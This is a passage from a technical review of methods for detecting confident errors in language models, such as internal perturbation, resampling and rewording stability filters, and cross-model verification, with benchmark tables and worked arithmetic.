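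The gain also didn't appear in every setting. Qwen3-4B showed none on SQuAD. Adding ASMI to a filter trained on sequence probability and entropy made no clear difference at coverages of 70% to 90%, so an operator who wants to answer most questions would gain little from it.

On BabiQA, the useful signal from masking was disagreement between the masked versions of the model. In one error, Qwen3-4B confidently placed someone in the bedroom when the story put them in the garden. Most masked versions repeated "bedroom", but a minority answered "garden". Averaging the predictions added little, because the entropy of the average ranked answers almost exactly as a single pass did. With images, averaging helped more than measuring disagreement.

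The method worked less well for Llama-2-7B on the same stories. Masking hardly changed the model's predictions, whether they were right or wrong, and the average MI was 0.002 in both cases. The unweighted ASMI score detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for sequence probability.

### Why masking fails on closed-book questions

On TriviaQA, ASMI matched sequence probability with Mistral-7B (0.78 for both) and scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower with the other three models. Kim and colleagues had expected this. When a model answers from a text, attention heads have to carry the relevant words to the answer, and an error often means that this transfer went wrong. When a model answers from memory, the fact is mostly stored in the feed-forward blocks, according to several studies of how models recall facts. The heads only extract it. Masking the heads tests this extraction, which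 happens whether or not the stored knowledge is reliable.

Another experiment supports part of this account. For each of the 200 tokens with the highest MI, the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most to it. Removing four heads changed the predicted token 57% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 19% to 41% of the time on the grounded datasets. Tokens with low MI almost never changed. So closed-book answers are at least as fragile as grounded ones, but their fragility is a poor indicator of whether they are wrong.

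They also ran the SQuAD questions without their passages. ASMI scored 0.034 below sequence probability with the passages, a difference that could be chance, and 0.054 below without them, which was statistically significant. They regard this as the same boundary within one dataset. But the two differences are similar and their margins of error overlap considerably, so the TriviaQA results are much better evidence for the boundary.

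### Noise in the feed-forward blocks

If facts are stored in the feed-forward blocks, disturbing those blocks might work better on closed-book questions. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, add noise there, though they chose the location for other reasons. They generate each answer in this way:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and a small maximum $\alpha$ for each of the block's internal values.
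2. Add these numbers at every token, in roughly the top third of the layers.
3. Let the model write its answer with ordinary random sampling.

They repeat this with new numbers until they have ten answers, which can be generated in parallel, and compute the entropy of the final answers. The numbers stay the same from layer to layer, because independent noise in different layers could cancel out. Adding fixed numbers to these values has about the same effect as shifting some of the model's parameters, so each answer comes from a slightly different model.

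The table gives the AUROC for ten ordinary samples, then for ten samples with noise. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, CSQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, and TriviaQA is again closed-book.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
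| Mistral, 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 0.046 on arithmetic, 0.020 on common sense and 0.011 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over a chain of reasoning, whereas trivia answers are short. Noise in the blocks that supposedly store facts thus helped least on trivia, which relies on recalling facts. This makes it unlikely that ASMI failed merely because masking disturbed the wrong part of the network, though it doesn't refute that explanation, since the models and measures differ.

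Noise and a higher sampling temperature both make answers more varied, but for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 brought a further gain on arithmetic, while raising the temperature to 1.0 did not. The noise also left the accuracy of the most common answer nearly unchanged, at 24.1% compared with 23.6%.

In tests on Llama 3.2, the same study compares internal noise with an input change that shuffles the worked examples in the prompt.

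| Perturbation | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, resampling only | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.783 |
| Internal noise | 0.827 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Both | 0.828 | 0.730 | 0.792 |

Internal noise was much better than shuffling the examples on arithmetic and about as good on the other two. Shuffling is a mild change that doesn't alter the question's wording, so careful rewording might have done better.

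### A perturbation that moves right answers more

All the internal methods so far treat change as a bad sign. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, do the opposite with a method called sample-specific prompting. The language model first writes a sentence that alters the tone of an answer without contradicting it, and the method adds this sentence after the answer. A small trained network then adjusts the vectors that represent the sentence. A second one converts the model's hidden states with and without the sentence into vectors $\tilde{z}$ and $z$, and the score is

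$$1 - \cos(z, \tilde{z})$$

The researchers trained both networks on 100 labelled answers. Training pushes the cosine below 0.3 for right answers and above 0.7 for wrong ones, so a large change is evidence that an answer is right.

Their reasoning starts from a model's estimate that its own answer is true. To use made-up figures, this estimate may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for a right answer when the added sentence obscures the evidence. For a wrong answer, it may start at 0.3 and have little room to fall. The argument doesn't cover confident errors, for which the estimate would also start at 0.9. ODIN offers a partial precedent, because familiar images responded more strongly to its perturbation than unfamiliar ones did. But in their method, training imposes the direction, so success doesn't show that right answers naturally move more.

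Averaged over four sets of questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.754 with Llama 3 and 0.727 with Qwen2.5, compared with 0.619 and 0.595 for semantic entropy. A simple classifier trained on the unperturbed hidden states reached 0.717 and 0.680, so the perturbation and the other added components improved AUROC by only about 0.04. Without the second network, the method's AUROC with Llama 3 fell to 0.658. The trained parts transferred fairly well in one test. After training on TriviaQA, they had an AUROC of 0.739 on TyDi QA, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 0.671 for the simple classifier.

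### Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores every token instead of giving the whole response a single score, to help readers find which line of a long solution to check. The method perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The random version adds very slight noise to the embeddings of the whole question and response 20 times, and measures how much each token's log probability varies. The adversarial version uses the gradient to take one small step that makes the whole response less probable, and measures how much less probable each token becomes.

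One of their examples is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and trades places with Claire, but Llama 3.1 writes that Claire is now left midfielder. Later it begins its final sentence with "At". Noise affected the two tokens very differently:

| Token | Probability | Probability with noise | Change in $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" (the mistake) | 0.773 | 0.696 | −0.40 |
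| "At" | 0.252 | 0.248 | −0.02 |

A search for improbable tokens would flag "At", although its low probability only means that "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The last column shows the change in the token's lead over all its alternatives combined. The lead fell almost 20 times as much for "left" as for "At". A perturbation has to produce this kind of difference to add information beyond confidence, and the mild image changes mostly did not.

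To test the method more widely, the researchers collected 300 faulty responses to mathematics problems and 300 to logic puzzles from each model. They counted how often the first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences that a method rated most uncertain. Choosing sentences at random would include it about 10% of the time.

| Method | Maths: Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Logic: Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
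|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Noise in the weights (TokUR) | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Random embedding noise | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Adversarial step | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

The adversarial step did best in every column, and it added only 0.28 seconds to an average response time of 12.8 seconds. It still missed the first error more than half the time. Every response in this test contained a mistake, so the figures measure how well the method locates an error, but not how well it recognises that a response is faulty.

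The sentences that the adversarial step flags can also help correct answers. On a set of precalculus problems, Llama solved 33% with a single answer and 43% with a majority vote. The adversarial step then flagged a tenth of the sentences in doubtful responses, GPT-5.6 reviewed them, and Llama revised its work. This raised the figure to 51%, compared with 43% when the sentences were chosen by low token probability.

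The advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues asked the models to write biographies of celebrities and tried to detect false claims in them. Embedding perturbation had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68, while a method that checks each claim against several resampled biographies had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts arise differently from faulty deductions. A wrong deduction depends on the preceding lines, so slightly perturbing those lines can change it, whereas a false date in a biography may have little connection to the text before it.

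## Which confident errors survive resampling and rephrasing?

A stability filter runs a question through a model several times, with or without changes to the input, and accepts the answer only if it stays the same. How well the filter works depends on the share of right answers that stay the same and the share of wrong answers that do.

### What a stability test must achieve

Take 1,000 answers that a model gives with high confidence, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Suppose that 96% of the right answers are stable, so the filter passes 912 of them and withholds 38. The outcome then depends on the errors:

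| Share of wrong answers that are stable | Errors that pass | Coverage | Retained error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 91.7% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 25 | 93.7% | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 45 | 95.7% | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| 96% | 48 | 96.0% | 5.0% | 0.50 |

Without the filter, 5% of the answers are wrong. The filter nearly halves that rate if half of the errors are stable. If 90% are stable, the rate hardly changes, and a person who checks the 43 withheld answers will find only five mistakes.

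Let $e$ be the error rate before filtering, $r$ the retained error, and $s_R$ and $s_W$ the shares of right and wrong answers that are stable. Then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \frac{s_W}{s_R}$$

Retained error depends on the ratio of the two shares, so a harsher perturbation doesn't necessarily help. If it lowers the share of errors that stay stable from 50% to 40% but also lowers the share of right answers that stay stable from 96% to 77%, retained error stays at 2.7% and coverage drops to 75%.

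The last column gives the AUROC, which for a test with only two outcomes is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(s_R - s_W)$. Here, a test with an AUROC of 0.73 catches half of the confident errors and wrongly flags only 4% of the right answers, although 0.73 may look mediocre.

### Errors that no equivalent input can reveal

Some errors stay the same under every perturbation that preserves the right answer. Let $f^*(x)$ be the right answer to an input $x$, expressed as a number, and suppose that the model's answer is always off by the same amount $c$:

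$$\hat{f}(x) = f^*(x) + c$$

The two functions have the same gradient everywhere. The angle between their gradients is therefore zero, and so is the variance in the lemma by Song and colleagues, which concerns small changes to the input. Here the result holds for large changes too. If $x'$ is any input with the same right answer as $x_0$, then

$$\hat{f}(x') = f^*(x') + c = f^*(x_0) + c = \hat{f}(x_0)$$

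Resampling and rephrasing don't expose systematic errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Because its answers agree, the model looks completely certain.

A model can give different answers to different inputs and still make errors that survive perturbation. An image classifier that has learned the labels "wolf" and "husky" the wrong way round will mislabel a wolf at every angle and brightness. A language model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can give that answer however the question is worded. Perturbation doesn't reveal these errors because it tests whether a model treats equivalent inputs alike, and these models do.

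The test also flags a correct answer to $x_0$ if the model is wrong about some equivalent inputs, because its answers then vary.

Comparing several separately trained networks has the same limitation. A prediction's expected squared error is the sum of the noise in the data, the variance of the predictions and the square of their bias, which is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Disagreement between networks can reveal the variance, but measuring the bias requires knowing the truth. *Position* illustrates this with an ensemble trained on points from an oscillating curve. In one region, the networks missed the true curve in the same way and disagreed little. Each network also estimated the noise in the data, and those estimates were too high in that region. This gave some warning, but it would have led a reader to blame noisy data when there was almost no noise there.

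The argument shows that stable errors can exist, but only experiments can show how common they are.

### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error by a strict test:

1. The model answers the question by always choosing the most probable token, and the answer is wrong.
2. It answers 15 more times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
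3. All 16 answers have the same meaning, according to the two-way entailment test that semantic entropy also uses.

The definition includes some errors that the model does not always repeat. If each sample has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong answer, all 15 will agree on it 46% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors separate right answers from self-consistent errors, and from all other errors. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on school science questions (SciQ) and trivia:

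| Detector | SciQ: self-consistent errors | Other errors | TriviaQA: self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Classifier trained on the internal state | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy drops from being the best detector that needs no training to being no better than guessing. The same happened with three other models, where its AUROC on these errors was between 0.36 and 0.54.

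Much of this fall follows from the definition of semantic entropy. If all samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0, its lowest possible value, so a right answer can tie with the error but never look more certain. If all the errors are of this kind and a share $t$ of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is $t/2$, which is at most 0.5. This limit is only approximate in these tests because the detector used ten samples instead of 15, but an AUROC of 0.46 is about what we would expect if 92% of the right answers were also unanimous.

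The selection also raises the other figure, because each remaining error has at least one differing answer by definition, so semantic entropy is bound to do well on them. An operator faces a mixture of these errors and self-consistent ones. If half of the model's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the AUROC over all errors would be about 0.67.

The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the researchers didn't use those detectors' scores to select the errors. On SciQ, detection performance dropped from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True), the model's estimate that its answer is true, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for the classifier. Self-consistent errors are therefore harder to detect with every method, but the model's internal state still contains some evidence of them. Adding a second model's internal state improved detection further.

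Tan and colleagues resampled each question but did not rephrase it. Some of these errors might well have changed if the questions had been reworded, so the study can't show how many confident errors perturbation would miss.

### Do larger models make more stable errors?

The same study counted errors for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

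This trend may depend on how hard the questions are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error on each question into bias and variance. They drew at least 30 answers to each question, with different worked examples in the prompt for the multiple-choice tests, and calculated the share of total error that came from variance. For example, a model might get half of its answers to two yes-or-no questions right. If it always gets one question right and the other wrong, all of its error is bias. If it gets each question right half of the time, its squared error per question is 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so variance makes up half of the error.

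As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, the variance share on easy questions fell and their remaining errors became more consistent, as Tan and colleagues also found on school science. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. A stability test may therefore catch a larger model's mistakes more easily on hard questions than on easy ones.

Hägele and colleagues also found that errors were less consistent on questions where a model reasoned for longer. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, and found that wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. Both findings could hold if reasoning makes errors more alike overall, but long reasoning makes them less alike.

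### How often is a unanimous answer wrong?

The studies by Tan and by Hägele describe the errors, but an operator also needs to know how many correct answers pass the same filter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate this. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant asked every assigned question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

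Agreement among samples only weakly predicted correctness. The rank correlation between the share of samples that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 would mean no relationship.

The following table treats agreement of at least 80% as the filter on GPQA. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

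| Model | Error rate, all answers | Coverage | Retained error | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 83% | 71% |

The filter was useful for GPT-4.1 mini, whose wrong answers passed much less often than its right ones. For the full GPT-4.1, it withheld almost a quarter of the answers and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The full model was no more accurate than mini on these questions, but it repeated its answers more often, whether they were right or wrong. Ding suggests that this repetition may be a side effect of post-training, which also worsened GPT-4's calibration.

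The participants did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than mini, at the same accuracy. Results were similar in a small test of three Anthropic Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, more than the other two, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Among the answers on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 80% agreement, 20% were wrong.

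Many confident errors survived a change in the instructions. Participants wrote their own prompts, yet GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who asked them, and on 50% for at least one participant. However, only two or three participants asked each question on average.

Ding also found that some questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. These faults particularly inflate the number of stable errors, because a model that has learned the true answer will keep repeating it. If the key were wrong for one question in 100, up to ten of the 1,000 answers at the start of this section could be correct but counted as errors, and most of those would pass a stability test.

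### Shuffling the answer options

On multiple-choice questions, a model may repeat an answer because it is biased toward a certain position in the list. Resampling can't reveal this, since the options stay in the same order. Ding therefore put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and asked each version 50 times.

The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order of the options on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose the last option, D, only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for random choice.

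With only 48 questions, the drops in accuracy are uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that much of the agreement under resampling depended on the order of the options, so perturbing the input can reveal instability that resampling misses. Many of the answers that changed had been correct, so a filter based on shuffling would have withheld correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Errors that survive a change of prompt

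In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured what share of errors were stable on different kinds of questions. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice benchmarks, using 10 to 50 variations of each prompt. They shuffled the worked examples for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the answer options for Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. For Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of an encyclopedia text, they used automatic paraphrases. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen variations of its prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time.

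Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same when the prompt changed, while errors on Med-HALT changed much more often. Wiki-FACTOR was in between. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how stable their answers are. Two Llama models were both right about 35% of the time on Med-HALT, but the older one changed its choice on about 60% of the questions and the newer one on 31%.

The stable errors on TruthfulQA often match well-known stories. Asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama 3 always chose Rosa Parks. The benchmark's answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months before Parks. Asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model answered that the mouse will ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a popular children's book. The unstable errors on Med-HALT more often concerned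 numbers, and the model switched between values. This pattern is consistent with stable errors being caused by claims repeated in the training text, and unstable ones being guesses caused by missing knowledge.

The researchers also tested whether four common detection scores track correctness or stability. Across the 16 models, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then of stable and unstable answers. The averages differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. This is weaker evidence than an AUROC, which would measure how well a score separates individual answers. The results still suggest that the scores mainly measure stability, and that they are least useful where stable errors are most common.

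These models are small by current standards, and shuffling examples is a much milder change than rewording a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded versions of four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, more than 23% in the most extreme case. Often at least one wording produced the right answer even when others did not. Rewording can therefore expose many errors, but since accuracy hardly changes, about as many answers must switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

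### Ten kinds of change on financial exams

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, come closest to measuring both shares from the stability arithmetic on recent models. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which requires calculations with financial tables. A language model changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants for each, and a second model checked the variants. They then compared the answer to the original question with the answers to the three variants.

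The researchers compute the consistency score by dividing the entropy of the four answers by its maximum, $\ln 4$, and subtracting the result from one. A three-to-one split scores 0.59, and four answers can't produce any score between that and 1, so on multiple-choice questions only a unanimous answer reaches the threshold of 0.8. This explains why the number of stable errors barely changed when they tried thresholds between 0.6 and 1, though they present this stability as a sign that the effect is robust.

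| | Stable | Unstable | Share stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 19,579 | 1,577 | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers | 1,213 | 801 | 60.2% |

These figures are fairly close to the more favourable case in the arithmetic above, where half of the errors were stable. The filter passed 89.7% of the answers, including most of the wrong ones, and reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. About a third of the withheld answers were wrong, so a person checking them would find errors at almost four times the rate among all answers.

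Stable errors made up 48% of all errors on the first CFA level, 58% on the second, 60% on the market technicians' exam and 83% on FinQA. A wrong calculation method may survive changes to the question more easily than a wrong guess at a multiple-choice answer, though the study doesn't test this.

The next table breaks down the stable errors by type of change. It leaves out negation, which reverses the question's meaning and so changes the correct answer. The middle columns give stable wrong answers as a share of all answers, and the last column shows how many of these errors had four identical answers.

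| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 5.3% | 6.4% | 68% |
| Asking again with different reasoning instructions | 4.9% | 5.0% | 70% |
| Translating it | 4.0% | 4.3% | 79% |
| Reordering the options | 4.4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Relabelling the options | 4.4% | 3.9% | 100% |
| Rewording the wrong options | 3.5% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Swapping symmetric conditions | 4.4% | 6.3% | 93% |
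| Adding true context | 5.3% | 9.5% | 75% |
| Adding irrelevant text | 9.7% | 7.8% | 0% |

No type of change eliminated the stable errors. Rewording left slightly more of them than asking again with different reasoning instructions, which is disappointing for perturbation, although the two types may not have covered the same questions. The study doesn't report the error rate for each type, so readers can't convert the middle columns into shares of errors. The rates must differ, since GPT-5.5's 9.7% for irrelevant text is higher than the overall error rate of 8.7%.

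The variation in the last column probably reflects how many FinQA questions each type of change included, so the column is less informative about the types themselves than it seems. Over all ten types, 942 of the 1,213 stable errors had identical answers. The remainder, 271, is exactly the number of stable errors on FinQA, the only set with free-form answers. Changes to the options apply only to multiple-choice questions, where a score above 0.8 already requires identical answers.

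### Right answers that change under rewording

A filter also fails when correct answers change under rewording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but make other models fail. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, and another model judged whether each rewording kept the meaning.

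On simple factual questions, a single rewording made GPT-5 answer incorrectly in about 10% of cases, and at least one of five rewordings did so in 25% to 26%. The effect was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 4% to 6% for one rewording and 12% to 15% for five. It was much larger for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the model that had provided the feedback during training. On the simple factual questions, 87% of its right answers became wrong under at least one of five rewordings.

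These rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the training rewarded failures. Some of the original answers may also have been lucky guesses that resampling would have changed too. But the rates still show the risk of requiring agreement across several demanding rewordings. If the stable share of the 950 right answers drops from the original 96% to 74%, while half of the 50 wrong ones stay stable, coverage falls from 94% to 73% and the error rate among retained answers rises from 2.7% to 3.4%.

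### Right answers under misleading pressure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found a far larger effect when they added misleading text to the prompt. They selected 995 questions that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. The misleading text reduced accuracy on these questions from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

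A model that drops a correct answer after seeing other people's wrong answers may still have known it. Rephrasing a question adds no evidence about the answer, so it should not change a good reasoner's mind, but other people's answers are evidence even when they are wrong. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the correct answer to a question with two options, which is odds of 19 to 1. Three independent speakers, each right 80% of the time, then all give the wrong answer. Each speaker shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so the new odds are 19 to 64, and the model should now be only 23% confident in its original answer. Switching would be a mistake only because the speakers were wrong, which the model had no way of knowing.

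Some of the tests put less evidence in the prompt. In one version, the speakers mention only true facts about a similar person, such as Leibniz when the answer is Newton. These facts don't contradict the right answer, so a change in the model's answer is more clearly a weakness of the model. But they may still suggest that the question is about the similar person, which a faithful rewording would not do.

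This is also a problem for iterative prompting, described earlier, which inserts a candidate answer into the prompt and treats copying as a sign of ignorance. Models can evidently copy a suggestion even when they would otherwise give the right answer every time. Xu and colleagues put pressure only on right answers, so their results don't show whether wrong answers would have changed more often. If only 33.8% of right answers survive, keeping only the surviving answers lowers the error rate only if less than 33.8% of wrong answers survive.

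### Neighbor consistency

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which right answers would withstand the pressure. They reasoned that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. For the question about the mathematician, these might concern other parts of his career. Their dataset has about eight such neighbor questions for each target question. If the model answers the target question correctly with frequency $p_0$ and the $m$ neighbor questions with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the neighbor-consistency score is

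$$S = p_0 \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \right)^{1/m}$$

If a model always answers the target question correctly, and answers three neighbor questions correctly 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is $0.4^{1/3} \approx 0.74$. If it never answers one of the neighbor questions correctly, its score is 0.

The researchers took questions that each model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell with a single piece of misleading input from other speakers, which is a milder test than the one that reduced accuracy to 33.8%:

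| Model | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3, 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Self-consistency was nearly perfect in both groups, so the neighbor questions provided information that resampling could not. When all the other speakers named the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy dropped to 62% in the low group and 81% in the high group, but it recovered markedly if just one speaker gave the right answer. Asking the model to reconsider its answer also helped, reducing the fall in accuracy for Qwen3's low group from 28.8% to 16.0%. Written reasoning had mixed effects and made Qwen2.5's low group do worse.

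In this form, the score can't be used to detect errors, because calculating $p_0$ requires the right answer to the target question and the other terms require the right answers to the neighbor questions. An operator could drop $p_0$ and use only neighbor questions with known answers, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether that would separate right answers from confident errors. It might catch a guess about an obscure mathematician. It would be less likely to catch the error about Rosa Parks, since a model can answer many questions about her life correctly and still repeat the popular version of the story.

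## What other evidence can expose a stable error?

When a model repeats a false claim under every rewording of a question, the claim may still conflict with other models' answers or a reference book, and the model's internal state may differ from its state when it makes a true claim. To use this evidence, the operator needs other models, a reliable source of facts, or graded answers from which to learn how the internal states differ.

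### Cross-checking with a second model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, combined rewording with a second model, the verifier. Their method checks an answer from a target model in four steps:

1. The target model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. The target model answers the rewordings. The verifier answers the rewordings and the original question.
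3. A language model compares each new question and answer, as a pair, with the original pair. It compares pairs because a rewording can turn a "no" into a "yes" without changing the claim.
4. The method computes the share of pairs that disagree with the original and combines the shares:

$$Z = Z_{Q} + \lambda\,(Z_{M} + Z_{QM})$$

$Z_Q$ is the share for the target model on the rewordings, $Z_M$ for the verifier on the original question, and $Z_{QM}$ for the verifier on the rewordings. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how much the operator trusts the verifier, and was 1 in most tests.

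For example, 3691 is prime, but GPT-3.5 answered that it is not, on the grounds that 7 and 13 divide it, and it answered "no" again when resampled. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, both GPT-3.5 and the verifier answered "yes".

On 500 questions of this kind, rewording alone gave an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.659 for resampling. This score means little because every number in the test was prime and every wrong answer was a "no" that the researchers had supplied. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question would have had an AUROC of 1 even if it could not do arithmetic.

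Two sets of 250 open questions show more clearly what the verifier adds. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the AUROC was 0.742 for resampling, 0.813 for rewording and 0.880 for the 33-billion-parameter verifier Guanaco. On Natural Questions, the figures were 0.705, 0.772 and 0.727 in the same order, so the verifier was less useful than rewording. Zhang and colleagues note that the verifier outperformed GPT-3.5 on the HotpotQA questions. A verifier may also refuse to answer. This happened often on questions about where US senators had studied, and adding Guanaco there reduced the share of false answers caught from 97.0% to 85.6%.

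Tan and colleagues, who defined self-consistent errors as wrong answers that survive 15 resamplings, use the verifier differently. It doesn't answer the question but reads the first model's answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on graded answers, then scores the verifier's hidden state. A second probe does the same for the model that wrote the answer, and the method combines the two scores:

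$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{writer}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The researchers choose $\lambda$ on labelled answers that they held back from training. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from self-consistent errors:

| Model | SciQ: own probe | With verifier | TriviaQA: own probe | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.792 | 0.847 |
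| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.825 | 0.840 | 0.863 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.747 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.933 |
| Mistral, 12B | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.850 |

The average gain was about 0.06, and about 0.08 when the probes were trained on the other dataset. These are useful improvements on errors that semantic entropy detects no better than chance.

Much of the gain may come from using a more capable model. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. But the larger verifier's probe scored 0.874 by itself, so the first model's state added only 0.005. An operator who can run the larger model on every answer might do better to have it answer the questions instead.

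The method depends on different models making different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but it covers one pair of models, and Llama has five times as many parameters and probably answered many of the questions correctly.

### Disagreement among several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model with a group of similar models and need only the text of their answers. Let $s$ be the similarity in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1. Let $r$ and $r'$ be answers from the model under test, and $q$ an answer from a model in the group. Then

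$$\text{AU} = 1 - \overline{s(r, r')}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \overline{s(r, q)}, \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

where the bars denote averages over all pairs. AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty and measures how much the model disagrees with itself. EU, for epistemic uncertainty, measures how much more it disagrees with the group. Their final score is the total, AU plus EU, which by definition is just TU, the average disagreement with the group.

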